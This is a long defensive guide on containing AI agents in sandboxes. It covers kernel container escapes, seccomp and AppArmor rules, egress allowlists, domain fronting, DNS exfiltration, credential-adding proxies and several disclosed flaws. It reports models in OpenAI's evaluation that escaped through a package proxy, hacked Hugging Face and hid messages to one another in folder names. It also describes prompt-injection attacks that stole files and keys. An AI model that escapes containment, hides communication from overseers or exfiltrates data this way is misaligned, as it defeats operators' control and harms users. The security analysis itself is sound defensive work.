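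Host programs are harder to reach because the attacker must be able to read a file from inside the container, and few host files are visible there. The host's runc program was an exception. After a flaw in 2019, runc's developers began giving each container a read-only view of it, partly so that all containers could share its cached copy. In a demonstration, Im altered that copy, which the host later ran as root, and gained control of a machine in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The attack depended on someone starting another process in the compromised container, which is another reason to avoid `docker exec` on a running observer.

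### The GNOME test of rootless Podman

GNOME, the desktop software project, builds and tests software that contributors submit in rootless Podman containers. A GNOME administrator wanted to know whether rootless mode would contain the flaw. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) describes a test on a Fedora 43 virtual machine with a vulnerable kernel.

An ordinary user in the container ran the public exploit, which altered the cached copy of `su`, a program that normally runs as root. Running `su` then gave the user a root prompt. But container root was mapped to user 1000 on the host, the account that ran Podman, so a process started from the root prompt ran on the host under that account. It couldn't change the host's system files or read its password file.

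The kernel allowed the process to become root, and only the mapping kept this from harming the host's own files. It refused one attempt, but only because a debugging tool was attached to the process. The administrator had introduced the test as a way to see the kernel reject the escalation.

The test supports the claim that becoming root in the container did not make the attacker root on the host. This is narrower than the post's conclusion that "none of it mattered outside the namespace boundary". The attacker also altered the file, and user IDs had no effect on this because Copy Fail requires only read permission. According to Docker, the altered pages are visible to the host and every other container that uses the same file. The post doesn't report starting a second container from the same image to check `su` there.

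Docker's account is more reliable, because it follows from how the page cache works and Im demonstrated the effect between containers. At GNOME, one contributor's job could, without root, alter a compiler in a shared image and so change the software that the next contributor's job builds. The administrator seems aware that the protection has limits, since the post says GNOME will use this arrangement "at least for now" while it looks into microVMs.

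The administrator also had to turn off the container's seccomp filter to trace the attack, so the test doesn't show whether a filter would have stopped it. Docker was working on that question the same week.

### Docker's first fix broke 32-bit programs

Programs use the kernel's encryption routines by opening an AF_ALG socket. Few programs need these sockets, and Copy Fail doesn't work without them. Docker's default seccomp filter allowed them until version 29.4.2, released on May 1.

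Blocking AF_ALG requests made through the usual system call, `socket`, was easy. Its first argument is a number that identifies the kind of socket, and a seccomp filter can check that number against a list. But Linux also has an older call, `socketcall`, which combines many network operations and takes their arguments in a block of memory. The filter can't read that memory, so it couldn't distinguish a request for an AF_ALG socket from a request for a normal connection. Docker therefore blocked `socketcall` altogether.

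Programs written in Go and compiled for 32-bit processors always used `socketcall`, as did older versions of the standard C library. Docker's developers had assumed that only very old programs still did, because Linux had offered 32-bit programs a direct alternative since version 4.3. Networking stopped working in many 32-bit programs, including SteamCMD, a tool for running game servers, and Wine, which runs Windows software. Docker couldn't fix this by exempting 32-bit containers, because a 64-bit program can switch to 32-bit mode and use `socketcall` too.

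Docker 29.4.3, released on May 6, allowed `socketcall` again and moved the main check to the Linux security modules. AppArmor and SELinux check the request when the kernel creates the socket. By then the kernel has read the arguments from memory, so the modules can check what kind of socket was requested, whichever system call the program used. The new rules block only AF_ALG sockets. Docker kept the seccomp rule for `socket` as a second barrier because it works on every host.

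The security modules protect only the hosts that use them. On systems with SELinux, the administrator must also start Docker's engine with SELinux support, which is off by default. Docker therefore overstates the protection when it says that anyone running 29.4.3 or later is "not exposed". Docker acknowledges in the same article that `socketcall` remains open on a host without a security module.

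This matters for the forum observer because the rootless mode recommended for it doesn't support AppArmor. On an Ubuntu host with an unpatched kernel, a rootless observer would have had only the seccomp rule, which an attacker could get around through `socketcall`. The observer runs no 32-bit programs, so its operator can restore the rule that Docker withdrew by copying Docker's default filter, removing `socketcall` from the permitted calls and loading the copy with `--security-opt seccomp=`. The operator must then update the copy by hand whenever Docker tightens its default filter, as it did in November 2026, when version 29.10.0 blocked several obsolete kinds of socket.

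According to the summary Schneier quotes, the standard Kubernetes seccomp profile did not block AF_ALG, so Kubernetes users had to do something similar from the start.

### What would have protected the observer

| Protection | Effect on Copy Fail |
| --- | --- |
| `--read-only` | None, because the attacker never asks to write to the file |
| `--user 20001` and `--cap-drop ALL` | None, because any user could exploit the flaw |
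| `--network none` | None, because an AF_ALG socket doesn't use the network |
| `no-new-privileges` | Stops an altered `su` from giving the attacker root in the container, but doesn't protect libraries |
| A new container for each post | None while the altered page stays in memory |
| Rootless mode | Keeps container root from being root on the host, but doesn't protect shared files |
| Seccomp filter that blocks AF_ALG and `socketcall` | Blocks the attack |
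| AppArmor or SELinux rule against AF_ALG | Blocks the attack on hosts that enforce it |
| Patched kernel | Removes the flaw |
| Separate kernel for each container | Keeps the altered pages away from the host and other containers |

The launcher's test program should also try to open an AF_ALG socket, and the launcher should refuse to start if the attempt succeeds. An operator who can't patch the kernel immediately can disable the flawed module instead. CERT/CC gives one method for kernels that load the module on demand and another, which needs a restart, for kernels that have it built in.

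Blocking AF_ALG addresses only one flaw. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists eight more flaws from 2026 after Copy Fail, all in other parts of the kernel and all with public exploit code. Attackers were already using one of them, Bad Epoll. An operator should expect to install a new kernel and restart the host several times a year. They should also be prepared to stop the observer for a few days if an exploit appears before the fix, since a public forum's posts will still be there afterwards.

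Restarting also clears altered pages, but it destroys the evidence. If the operator suspects an attack, it is better to hash the image's files on the running machine before restarting and compare the hashes with those of the originals. An attacker who went on to gain root on the host could have changed the disk too, in which case the operator has to reinstall the host and replace the key the proxy held.

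## Egress allowlists and the Vercel Sandbox flaw

The forum observer can reach only one program outside its container, the proxy that forwards its requests to the model. Many AI agents need to reach more than that, so their operators write an egress allowlist, which names the only outside destinations a process may contact. The filter that enforces the list has to work out where each connection is going, often from data the untrusted program sends. In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported that code in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running untrusted programs, could send data to a server that was not on the allowlist.

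### One way out

An agent that needs several destinations can use the observer's arrangement, with no outside route and a single Unix socket to a proxy on the host. The proxy checks each requested destination against the allowlist.

Claude Code restricts its shell commands this way. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that commands can reach the internet only through a Unix socket connected to a proxy outside the sandbox, and that the restriction also covers any program they start. Anthropic argues that file and network limits depend on each other, because an agent with free network access could send out the user's keys, and an agent that could change any file could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

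Some operators only set an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which holds the proxy's address. Many programs read the variable and send their web requests there, but nothing forces them to. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) tested this on a small Kubernetes cluster with a proxy that refused everything. The proxy refused an ordinary web request from the agent's pod, but a direct connection from the same pod ignored the variable, reached the forbidden server and delivered its data.

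TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, describes a proposed scale that rates sandboxes from 0 to 4. Proxy variables score 1, for "cooperative" enforcement, and namespaces score 3. Proxy variables are still useful in a container with no direct route to the internet, because they give ordinary programs the proxy's address. A program that ignores them fails to connect.

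### One HTTPS request, step by step

Suppose a program in such a container wants to send a report to `https://api.example.com/v1/reports`. HTTPS is web traffic encrypted with a protocol called TLS.

The program can't reach a name server, so it sends the hostname to the proxy, which looks up the numeric address. The proxy therefore has the address it will connect to, but it relies on the name service for that address to be correct.

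The program sends its connection request in plain text, such as `CONNECT api.example.com:443`. The proxy can check the name and port against its allowlist, but it cannot determine what the program will do with the connection.

If the name is on the list, the proxy connects to the server and copies data in both directions. The program starts setting up encryption with a message that normally includes the server's name, unencrypted. This field, the Server Name Indication (SNI), lets a machine that serves many sites identify which one the visitor wants. The proxy can check that the SNI matches the name in the connection request, but the program wrote both.

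The server replies with a certificate, a signed document that ties the site's name to an encryption key. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the certificate, so the proxy can't read it and has to rely on the program to check it. An attacker's program can skip that check. Certificates protect a program from fake servers, but they give the operator little protection when an attacker controls the program.

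Finally, the program sends the request, which includes its method (`POST`), its path (`/v1/reports`), its data and a `Host` header that names the site again. All of this is encrypted, so the proxy can't check it and can only measure how much data passes and when.

### Filtering by address

The simplest filter checks the destination IP address. The kernel's firewall can do this for any protocol without a proxy, and a program can't give a false address and still reach the intended server.

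An IP address does not reliably identify who will receive the data. Content delivery networks, which serve websites from shared machines, put many unrelated sites behind the same address. Cloud services also change their addresses, and an operator who allows a whole range to keep up with the changes also allows traffic to every other customer's machines in that range. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, recommends address rules for fixed infrastructure and private networks, and host name rules for modern services.

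Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* warns that a rule allowing a host name does not narrow a rule allowing an address range. If a policy contains both, code can connect directly to any address in the range and skip the host-name check. A policy that allows only private addresses leaves DNS lookups unrestricted, so code can use them to send data out.

### Filtering by host name

Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the virtual machine that holds the untrusted code. According to Tuttle, it redirects every outgoing TCP connection to itself, so programs need no proxy settings and can't avoid it. For a connection to an ordinary site on the allowlist, it reads the SNI and passes the encrypted traffic through. The operator has no certificates to install, and the rule keeps working when the site's IP address changes.

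The main weakness of filtering by SNI is domain fronting. A program puts an approved domain in the SNI and a different one in the encrypted `Host` header. If the same content delivery network serves both sites and does not require the names to match, the request goes to the second site. Vercel notes that many providers reject such requests, but its firewall doesn't prevent them by default. Vercel advises users to list specific domains whose servers host nothing else.

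Anthropic's *Sandboxing* also acknowledges that Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections by the host name the client supplies, without decrypting traffic, so code in the sandbox could potentially use fronting to reach unlisted hosts. It warns against broad allowlist entries such as `github.com`, where an attacker can have an account too. Docker gives both warnings about the filter in its own agent sandboxes. Anthropic's documentation is a better guide than its launch article, which promised that a compromised Claude Code could not "phone home to an attacker's server".

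Claude Code starts with an empty list of allowed sites and asks the user the first time a command needs a new one. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to test them, calls this kind of "allow-once / run-many" approval inadequate and wants a person to approve each exception. NVIDIA also warns that people who see too many prompts approve them without reading, which makes its advice hard to follow for an agent that connects hundreds of times a day. An unattended observer has nobody to answer prompts. For this case, Claude Code has a setting called `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which Anthropic says blocks unlisted sites without a prompt.

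Even an empty allowlist needs to be tested. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a flaw in the tool behind Claude Code's sandbox. When the policy allowed no sites, which should be the strictest setting, the tool did not properly enforce the network restriction. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

### Filtering by decrypted request

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to check the method and path. The operator creates a private certificate authority (an issuer of certificates) and configures programs in the container to trust it. The proxy can then present its own certificate for `api.example.com`, read the request, and forward it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

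Vercel's firewall does this for sites that have special rules, with a separate certificate authority for each sandbox. One rule can force the `Host` header to the approved name, which defeats fronting. Others can accept `POST` requests to paths under `/v1/` and refuse all other requests. The refusal must be an explicit final rule, because a request that matches no rule goes straight to the site.

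Because the proxy decrypts traffic, it handles every password and document that passes through it unencrypted, which makes it a valuable target. Programs that carry their own list of trusted certificate authorities fail until someone reconfigures them. Some protocols don't work with this kind of decryption at all, and Vercel doesn't apply these special rules to Postgres connections.

A request with an approved method and path can still leak data, since an approved `POST` can carry a stolen file. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with a way out to the network can leak whatever the agent can read. The harm depends on what the approved service does with the data, and the package proxy in OpenAI's test environment is an example of a service that did too much.

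### Name lookups that carry data

A DNS lookup can send data to an outsider. If a program looks up `abc.attacker.example`, the local name server normally passes the query along until it reaches a server run by the owner of `attacker.example`, who can read the `abc` and send instructions back in the reply. Each part of a name can hold up to 63 characters. With a 32-character alphabet, each character carries 5 bits, so a 256-bit key takes 52 characters and fits in one lookup.

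In March 2026 the security firm BeyondTrust demonstrated this on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for AI agents. Its sandbox mode was supposed to block outside access but still performed name lookups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes how instructions in a data file could influence the code an agent wrote. That code then received commands through lookups and sent back the contents of stored files. The environment showed network access as disabled throughout.

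According to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), the finding has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, but Amazon decided that the service was working as intended. Amazon advised customers to use a different network mode for complete isolation and to filter lookups with a DNS firewall. It also changed its documentation to mention the lookups. The attacker could reach only data that the interpreter had permission to read, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that a default role could give access to every storage bucket in the customer's account.

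Allowing only one trusted name server does not solve the problem, because that server forwards queries to others. Vercel applies its list of approved names to lookups as well. With a proxy like the one in the HTTPS example, the container needs no lookups of its own, but the proxy must check each name against the list before looking it up. Otherwise, even a refused request would leak the name.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

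*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that AIR's researchers designed a certificate that code in the sandbox could send to an approved server. When that server handled the certificate, it made a request to a second server, which the attacker controlled, and the data left through that request. The attack did not depend on a false host name or a lookup. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so its firewall recorded nothing unusual.

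The mistake was to assume that data goes no further than the server the sandbox connects to. A destination filter can establish, at best, which server that is, and it can't control where that server sends the data next. A certificate serves as proof of identity, but it is also input that the receiving software has to parse and check, so whoever wrote it may be able to influence what that software does.

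Tuttle came close to describing the problem in August, writing on Vercel's site that the security boundary includes "every intentionally permitted destination". But Vercel's documentation in September told users that traffic flows only to endpoints that serve the approved name. The sandbox itself connected only to those endpoints, but its data could still reach others.

Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, so its response is known only through AIR. AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. AIR found no sign that attackers had used the flaw but could not rule it out. Hoffman also claimed that today's standard hardened sandboxes still let a rogue agent escape, which is more than a test of one product can show. But the assumption is common to destination filters, so users of other sandboxes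 have reason to check theirs.

Hoffman said the flaw also appeared to be old. If so, it was already there in August, when Vercel offered $1 million in rewards for breaking its sandbox. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* lists defeating the firewall among the goals of that two-week contest. Even if outside attackers find flaws in two weeks, others may remain.

Until there is a fix, users can shorten their allowlists, since any approved server could be used to carry data out. Vercel's `deny-all` mode blocks all outgoing connections and lookups, which leaves no approved server to use. A decrypting proxy may also help if the certificate is sent during the encryption set-up, because the sandbox would then complete that set-up with the proxy instead of the approved server. The proxy itself would have to handle the certificate safely.

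### Connection Escrow

An ordinary allowlist approves a destination, and every later connection to it passes. Gopalakrishna, an independent researcher, built a prototype that decides on each connection separately. It works on Kubernetes pods, without any change to the agent:

1. A program in the pod asks the kernel to open a TCP connection. Before any packet leaves, a small program loaded into the kernel records the destination and substitutes the address of an interceptor on the same machine.
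2. The interceptor identifies the process, its program file and its pod. It reads the first data the process sends, up to 4 KiB, which usually includes the host name.
3. It sends these details to a verifier, which runs in a separate container and has its own signing key.
4. If the verifier approves, it signs a verdict that is valid once, for that connection, destination and first data. The interceptor then connects to the real destination.
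5. If no valid verdict arrives before a deadline, the interceptor resets the connection. A later approval has no effect.

The threat model assumes that the attacker fully controls the code in the pod and can start other programs, contact the verifier and replay old verdicts. It also assumes that the attacker can't escape from the pod, become root on the machine or read the verifier's key. Connection Escrow therefore adds to a container's other protections and depends on them.

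Gopalakrishna reports these results:

- The prototype passed all 36 security checks, which included forged, reused and late verdicts. The deadline in these tests was one second.
- Holding a connection took a median of 4.3 milliseconds when everything ran on one machine. Only 0.024 milliseconds went on the decision itself.
- On a single-machine Kubernetes cluster, six pods opened 600 connections. The system held and released all of them, with a median delay of 18 milliseconds.

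A few milliseconds hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for a model to respond. The security results are weaker evidence than the timings, because Gopalakrishna wrote both the system and the checks. The prototype also has known gaps: it doesn't cover IPv6, the newer form of internet address, and a pod may connect before the kernel program is in place. Lookups still go through the cluster's name server, so they can carry data out.

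Once the interceptor releases a connection, it no longer inspects the traffic. Gopalakrishna added an optional content check that copies outgoing data from the agent's memory just before encryption, so it doesn't need a decrypting proxy. The first version checked only the start of each connection. A test agent got past it by sending a harmless request and then a stolen secret over the same connection. The second version holds each piece of outgoing data until a model has scored it, and it stopped the secret in all three kinds of program tested.

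The content check protects against prompt injection but not against an attacker's own code, which can pass harmless data through the monitored encryption library while sending the real data another way. Gopalakrishna acknowledges this and relies on the connection check for hostile code. An operator who expects parser flaws, such as the forum observer's operator, should also rely on the connection check.

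### The forum observer's allowlist

Connection Escrow suits agents that need many destinations. The forum observer needs only one, because a separate program, the fetcher, downloads the posts. No program that has read a post can choose a web address.

| Program | What it may contact |
| --- | --- |
| Fetcher | The forum's server, through its own proxy |
| Parser that splits the response into posts | Nothing |
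| Observer | The model proxy's socket |
| Model proxy | The model provider's server |

The fetcher requests new posts from one fixed address. It doesn't open links in posts or follow redirects to other sites, and it passes the response on without parsing it. It should also run on a fixed schedule, because if it slowed down whenever the observers were busy, whoever runs the forum's server could learn something about them from the timing. A hostname filter is good enough for the fetcher's proxy, since the fetcher holds no secrets.

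The model proxy can be much stricter, as this outline of its rules shows. The provider's name and path are placeholders.

```
accept from:   /run/observer/model.sock
send to:       api.provider.example, port 443, whatever the request says
method:        POST
path:          exactly /v1/messages
body:          at most 512 KiB, one named model, no tools
anything else: refuse, and count the refusal
```

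The observer's requests reach the proxy unencrypted over the socket, so the proxy can read the method, path and body without a private certificate authority. The proxy adds the operator's key and forwards each request over its own TLS connection, where it sets the SNI and `Host` header and checks the provider's certificate. Because the observer takes no part in the TLS handshake, it can't use domain fronting or send the provider a client certificate. It also makes no DNS lookups.

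Code that has taken over the observer can still put any text in the part of the request body meant for the model, and the provider will receive it. To make use of this, the attacker must also get the text out of the provider's service. The proxy therefore blocks requests that turn on tools such as web search, which could make the provider's servers contact other sites.

The launcher already tests whether the proxy refuses a request to another destination. It should also test whether the proxy refuses a `GET` request, a request to a different path, and one that turns on a tool. Finally, it should send a request with another site's name in the `Host` header. The proxy may accept this request as long as it replaces the name before forwarding it. The operator can check the replacement by pointing the proxy at a test server and reading what arrives.

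## When an allowed destination becomes the way out: the OpenAI package proxy

Each service on an egress allowlist has its own connections. In July 2026, AI models OpenAI was testing reached the internet through the one service they had permission to use, an internal proxy for software packages. Even a service without a flaw can let data out if it accepts uploads from anyone with an account.

### A test environment with one way out

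OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some of the safeguards in its products so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents in isolated containers, where they sometimes needed software libraries, which programmers normally download as packages from public collections called registries. OpenAI (2026) limited the agents' network access to an internal proxy that fetched packages from the registries and kept copies. The proxy was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

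This design is sensible because the agents never contact a public registry, and a hundred agents that need the same library cause only one download. But the proxy needs internet access to fetch packages, and it has to process whatever the agents send it.

The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to reach the internet, looking for solutions to the evaluation's tasks. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's firewall had worked as intended. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the firewall blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly, and the agent then got out through the proxy.

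OpenAI had already tried patching the proxy. Agents had used a different flaw to reach the internet in May, and by early July they had administrator control of the proxy and were using it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the next day agents were getting out through another flaw.

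The agents had also misused the proxy without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI gave many of its research containers the same proxy credentials, which let agents write files as well as fetch packages. From May onward, agents in containers that OpenAI meant to keep separate left notes for each other on the proxy. After the rebuild, they put their messages in folder names instead. This would be a storage channel under the classification in Lampson's 1973 paper.

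Many of these agents were stuck. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among those 198. Summarizing a forum post is much easier, so an uncompromised observer has little reason to look for a way out of its container, but an attacker who has taken over the observer will look for one.

### The reachability rule

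A process can reach everything that its allowed services can be made to reach. An operator can use this rule to find out where data could end up after it reaches an approved service. An attacker may take over a service through a flaw, as the models did at OpenAI. With some services the attacker doesn't need a flaw. Docker's engine, for example, carries out requests from anyone who can open its socket.

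Suppose a coding agent's allowlist contains three services. Each arrow here means "can open a connection to".

```
agent ---> package proxy ---> any website
                         ---> build server ---> source code
agent ---> log collector ---> log database
agent ---> model proxy   ---> model provider
```

Someone once connected the package proxy to the build server so that the proxy would offer the company's own packages. While the three services work properly, the agent can install packages, add lines to the log and send questions to the model. Then an attacker who controls the agent takes over the package proxy.

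| System | What the agent can do before | What the attacker can do after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any website | Get packages from registries, through the proxy | Send and receive anything |
| Build server | Nothing beyond getting the company's packages | Send any request that the server accepts from the proxy |
| Source code | Nothing | Nothing, unless the build server has a flaw or supplies code on request |
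| Log database | Add lines, through the log collector | The same as before |
| Model provider | Ask questions, through the model proxy | The same as before |

The agent's allowlist still has three entries, and a test connection from the agent's container to an outside address would still fail. The operator therefore has to check what the services can connect to as well. In this example, the most urgent connection to remove is the package proxy's unrestricted web access.

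The rule describes the worst case, and an operator who applies it far enough will conclude that everything can reach everything. For example, a model provider's servers have internet access, so any observer that uses a remote model can in principle reach the whole internet. It seems reasonable to stop tracing connections at the provider, because an attacker who could take over its servers would have little use for a forum observer. But provider features such as web search still count as ways out, so the model proxy blocks them.

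### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first cut off all outgoing traffic from its research containers and required them to run in microVMs. It blocked their access to Artifactory and then removed Artifactory from that system.

OpenAI's longer-term plan comes close to the reachability rule. It now prohibits "direct or transitive Internet access" for high-risk or untrusted workloads and enforces the ban with technical controls. Across its research machines, it is limiting outgoing connections to approved destinations and closing indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links. Separate firewalls and gateways enforce these limits, and further controls should prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing them. It also monitors approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual traffic volumes.

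High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such code can still contact. It is also building tools that use its own models to test these barriers regularly.

High-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies cached web content if they need it for a specific task. This service deserves the same suspicion as the package proxy. In May, agents in an unrelated workload created a repository on an outside site through OpenAI's web cache, which was meant to give workloads controlled access to web content. A cache can send data out if it fetches pages on request, but not if it holds only pages fetched in advance. OpenAI's plan allows live fetching case by case for workloads that aren't high-risk.

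### An approved service and someone else's key

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with a short allowlist. The list has to include the server for Anthropic's API, which programs use to access its models.

In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could steal files through an allowed destination. Hidden instructions in a document told Claude to upload the user's files to Anthropic's server using the attacker's API key, which put the files in the attacker's account. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a similar attack also worked on Opus 4.5 in another test. PromptArmor credits Johann Rehberger with finding the weakness earlier in Claude's chat product, and says Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

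The network controls worked as designed. The egress proxy checked the destination, which was on the allowlist, and Anthropic's service accepted a valid key and stored the files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations but now thinks "capability grant" is a better description. Approving a site approves everything a program can do there, which in this case included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

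Anthropic fixed the problem with another proxy. It intercepts requests to the API and passes only those that carry the virtual machine's own session token, which blocks requests made with an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from elsewhere.

This proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic explains that its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. That rules out checking on the servers, but not on the user's own computer. The forum observer's model proxy runs on the host, where code that has taken over the container can't alter it.

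Any allowed site that accepts uploads has the same weakness. For example, the default allowlist in Docker's agent sandboxes includes `*.googleapis.com`, and Docker warns that this covers many services besides AI. One of them is Google's file storage. Listing exact host names helps but doesn't fully prevent the problem, since the Cowork attack needed only one approved server.

### Keeping the key outside the container

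The operator's key also needs protection, and the operator can't rely on a model to guard it. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step asked Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Attackers who can run code may not need the model. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a flaw in a sandbox service, which kept the user's credential in a process inside the sandbox. In the default setup, anyone with command-line access to the sandbox could read the credential from memory and impersonate the user.

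Attackers can use stolen keys very quickly. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers at Stony Brook University hid decoy keys in 300 public container images. In the first round of 100 images, bots tried more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute.

A credential-adding proxy, such as the forum observer's, keeps the key on the host. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works in its agent sandboxes:

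1. The agent finds a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, where it would expect a key, and sends an HTTPS request containing the placeholder.
2. The proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether its destination belongs to a service for which the user has stored a key.
3. If so, the proxy puts the real key in the request's authentication header and forwards the request.

An attacker inside the sandbox can't copy the key, so can't use it from another machine or after the sandbox is gone. But while the sandbox is running, the attacker can send any request the proxy allows, and the proxy will add the key. If a GitHub key allows deleting repositories, the attacker can delete them without seeing the key. The same applies to the SSH keys that programmers use to log in to servers and sign their work. Code in Docker's sandboxes can't read these keys but can have the host sign data with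 them.

A reply may also contain a key, for example if a service's error message repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy searches replies for keys that users set up as custom secrets and masks any it finds, including those in several common encodings. Docker acknowledges that the proxy can miss a key split across separate fields and that it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which programs use for continuous two-way communication. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, which collects vulnerability records, lists an October 2026 flaw in the masking of login tokens. The proxy compared host names inconsistently and could return the tokens unmasked.

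A proxy that adds the right key must also remove any other key, or the Cowork attack becomes possible again. stack.watch lists another flaw from October, CVE-2026-105452, in which Docker's proxy could forward a credential from inside the sandbox along with the proxy's own. Some services might then have accepted the request as coming from the attacker's account. Docker's documentation says the proxy doesn't remove credentials from unencrypted HTTP requests, so it is safer to block those requests.

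### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

In Docker Sandboxes, users can add kits, which are packages of tools and settings for an agent. A third-party kit declares which keys it needs and which sites should receive them, and the user approves the request. On November 30, 2026, Docker fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-136998) in how it enforced these approvals.

Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, found the flaw. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, explains that Docker recorded the approved sites, but on later runs it checked only whether the user had approved the service, such as Anthropic. If an update to the kit named an attacker's server as the new destination, the proxy would send the real key there without asking the user again. The log would show an ordinary permitted connection, with no record of the key.

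PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that the flaw affected every version from 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0. Thirteen integrations shared the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with an Anthropic test key, and the published findings do not confirm any widespread attacks.

Docker Sandboxes version 0.55.0 checks each destination against the approved list, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth, a login method that issues tokens. It now treats an approval that names no destinations as missing. Docker had made a similar change four weeks earlier, when version 0.51.0 stopped adding custom secrets that had no named destination.

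The microVM worked as intended throughout, and the key never entered it. The flaw was in the proxy, a trusted program outside the sandbox that read its destination from a file a stranger could update. The forum observer's model proxy avoids this flaw because its only destination is fixed in its own settings.

Upgrading doesn't protect a key that has already leaked. Anyone who ran third-party kits on an affected version should check the log for unfamiliar destinations, but replacing the keys is safer because the log can't show which connections carried a key.

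### Narrowing what an allowed service can do

The safest package proxy is none at all. The forum observer's libraries are already in its image, and an agent that installs software as it works can often take it from a directory that the operator filled beforehand. For Python packages, the commands look like this:

```bash
# On a separate machine with internet access
pip download --only-binary :all: --require-hashes \
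  -r requirements.txt -d packages

# In the container, with that directory mounted read-only
pip install --no-index --find-links /packages \
  --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
```

`--no-index` prevents pip, Python's package installer, from contacting a registry. `--require-hashes` makes it reject any file that doesn't match a hash in the operator's list. `--only-binary` protects the machine with internet access, because pip may otherwise run a package's code to find out what else the package needs.

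The drawback is that an agent can't install anything the operator didn't foresee. OpenAI accepted a similar cost after the incident, when it said its stricter controls would slow research. An operator who needs more flexibility can run a package store that has no outside route. A separate importer, which the agents can't contact, downloads packages and copies them in:

```
registries <--- importer ---> package store <--- agent
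```

The arrows again show who can open a connection. None leads out of the store, so an attacker who took it over would get mostly public software and couldn't connect to anything else from there. They could still tamper with packages that other agents install, so the hashes used to check packages should come from somewhere else. Agents also shouldn't have permission to write to the store, and agents that must stay separate shouldn't share one.

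If a service needs an outside route, the operator can allow only one account and one operation per destination. The forum observer's model proxy already accepts only `POST` requests to `/v1/messages`, so it would reject a file upload to the same server. It should also build the headers of each outgoing request itself and copy none from the observer, so that an attacker can't send their own key in a header.

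The account should serve no other purpose, and its key should permit only what the job requires. In the Stony Brook experiment, attackers used up the entire balance on the unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys but spent no tokens with the restricted ones.

Limits on request size and rate slow down bulk theft. Suppose an observer has access to 10 GB of private logs, and its proxy allows 100 requests an hour of at most 50 KB each. Sending out all the logs would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, which gives somebody time to notice. But a password fits in the first request, so these limits do little to protect small secrets.

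The forum observer's proxy could use these additional rules:

```
headers:   build a new set, and copy none from the observer
key:       add the operator's own, restricted to one model
requests:  at most 2 per container and 60 per minute in total
```

Two requests allow one retry. At 33,500 posts a day, about 23 posts arrive each minute, so the total limit leaves room for every observer to retry once. The observers currently share one socket, which makes it hard for the proxy to count each container's requests. The launcher would have to give each container its own socket.

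The model proxy needs an outside route. A second filter, running different software on a separate machine, can block the proxy from connecting to anything except the model provider. An attacker who took over the proxy would then have the operator's key but couldn't connect to the rest of the internet. They could still run up a bill with the provider, so the account also needs a spending limit.

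## A write-only output channel: the Agent Embassy design

A write-only output channel lets the observer deliver data but not read, list, change or delete what it has delivered. The forum observer comes close, because it prints one report and the launcher keeps it. Many agents instead save their results as files in a folder shared with the host. A developer built Agent Embassy in early 2026 to run an agent on the forum Moltbook. It uses such a folder and checks the files before the operator uses them. But the agent can still read and change its files there, so an attacker can use them to leave instructions for the agent's next run.

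### Three containers and two folders

Ashita Orbis' *Sandboxing AI Agents* describes the design. A screenshot on Willison's blog shows Moltbook's home page inviting people to have their agents read and follow a file of instructions from the site. Agents there also share skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that run with the agent's permissions. One of 286 public skills contained code for stealing credentials.

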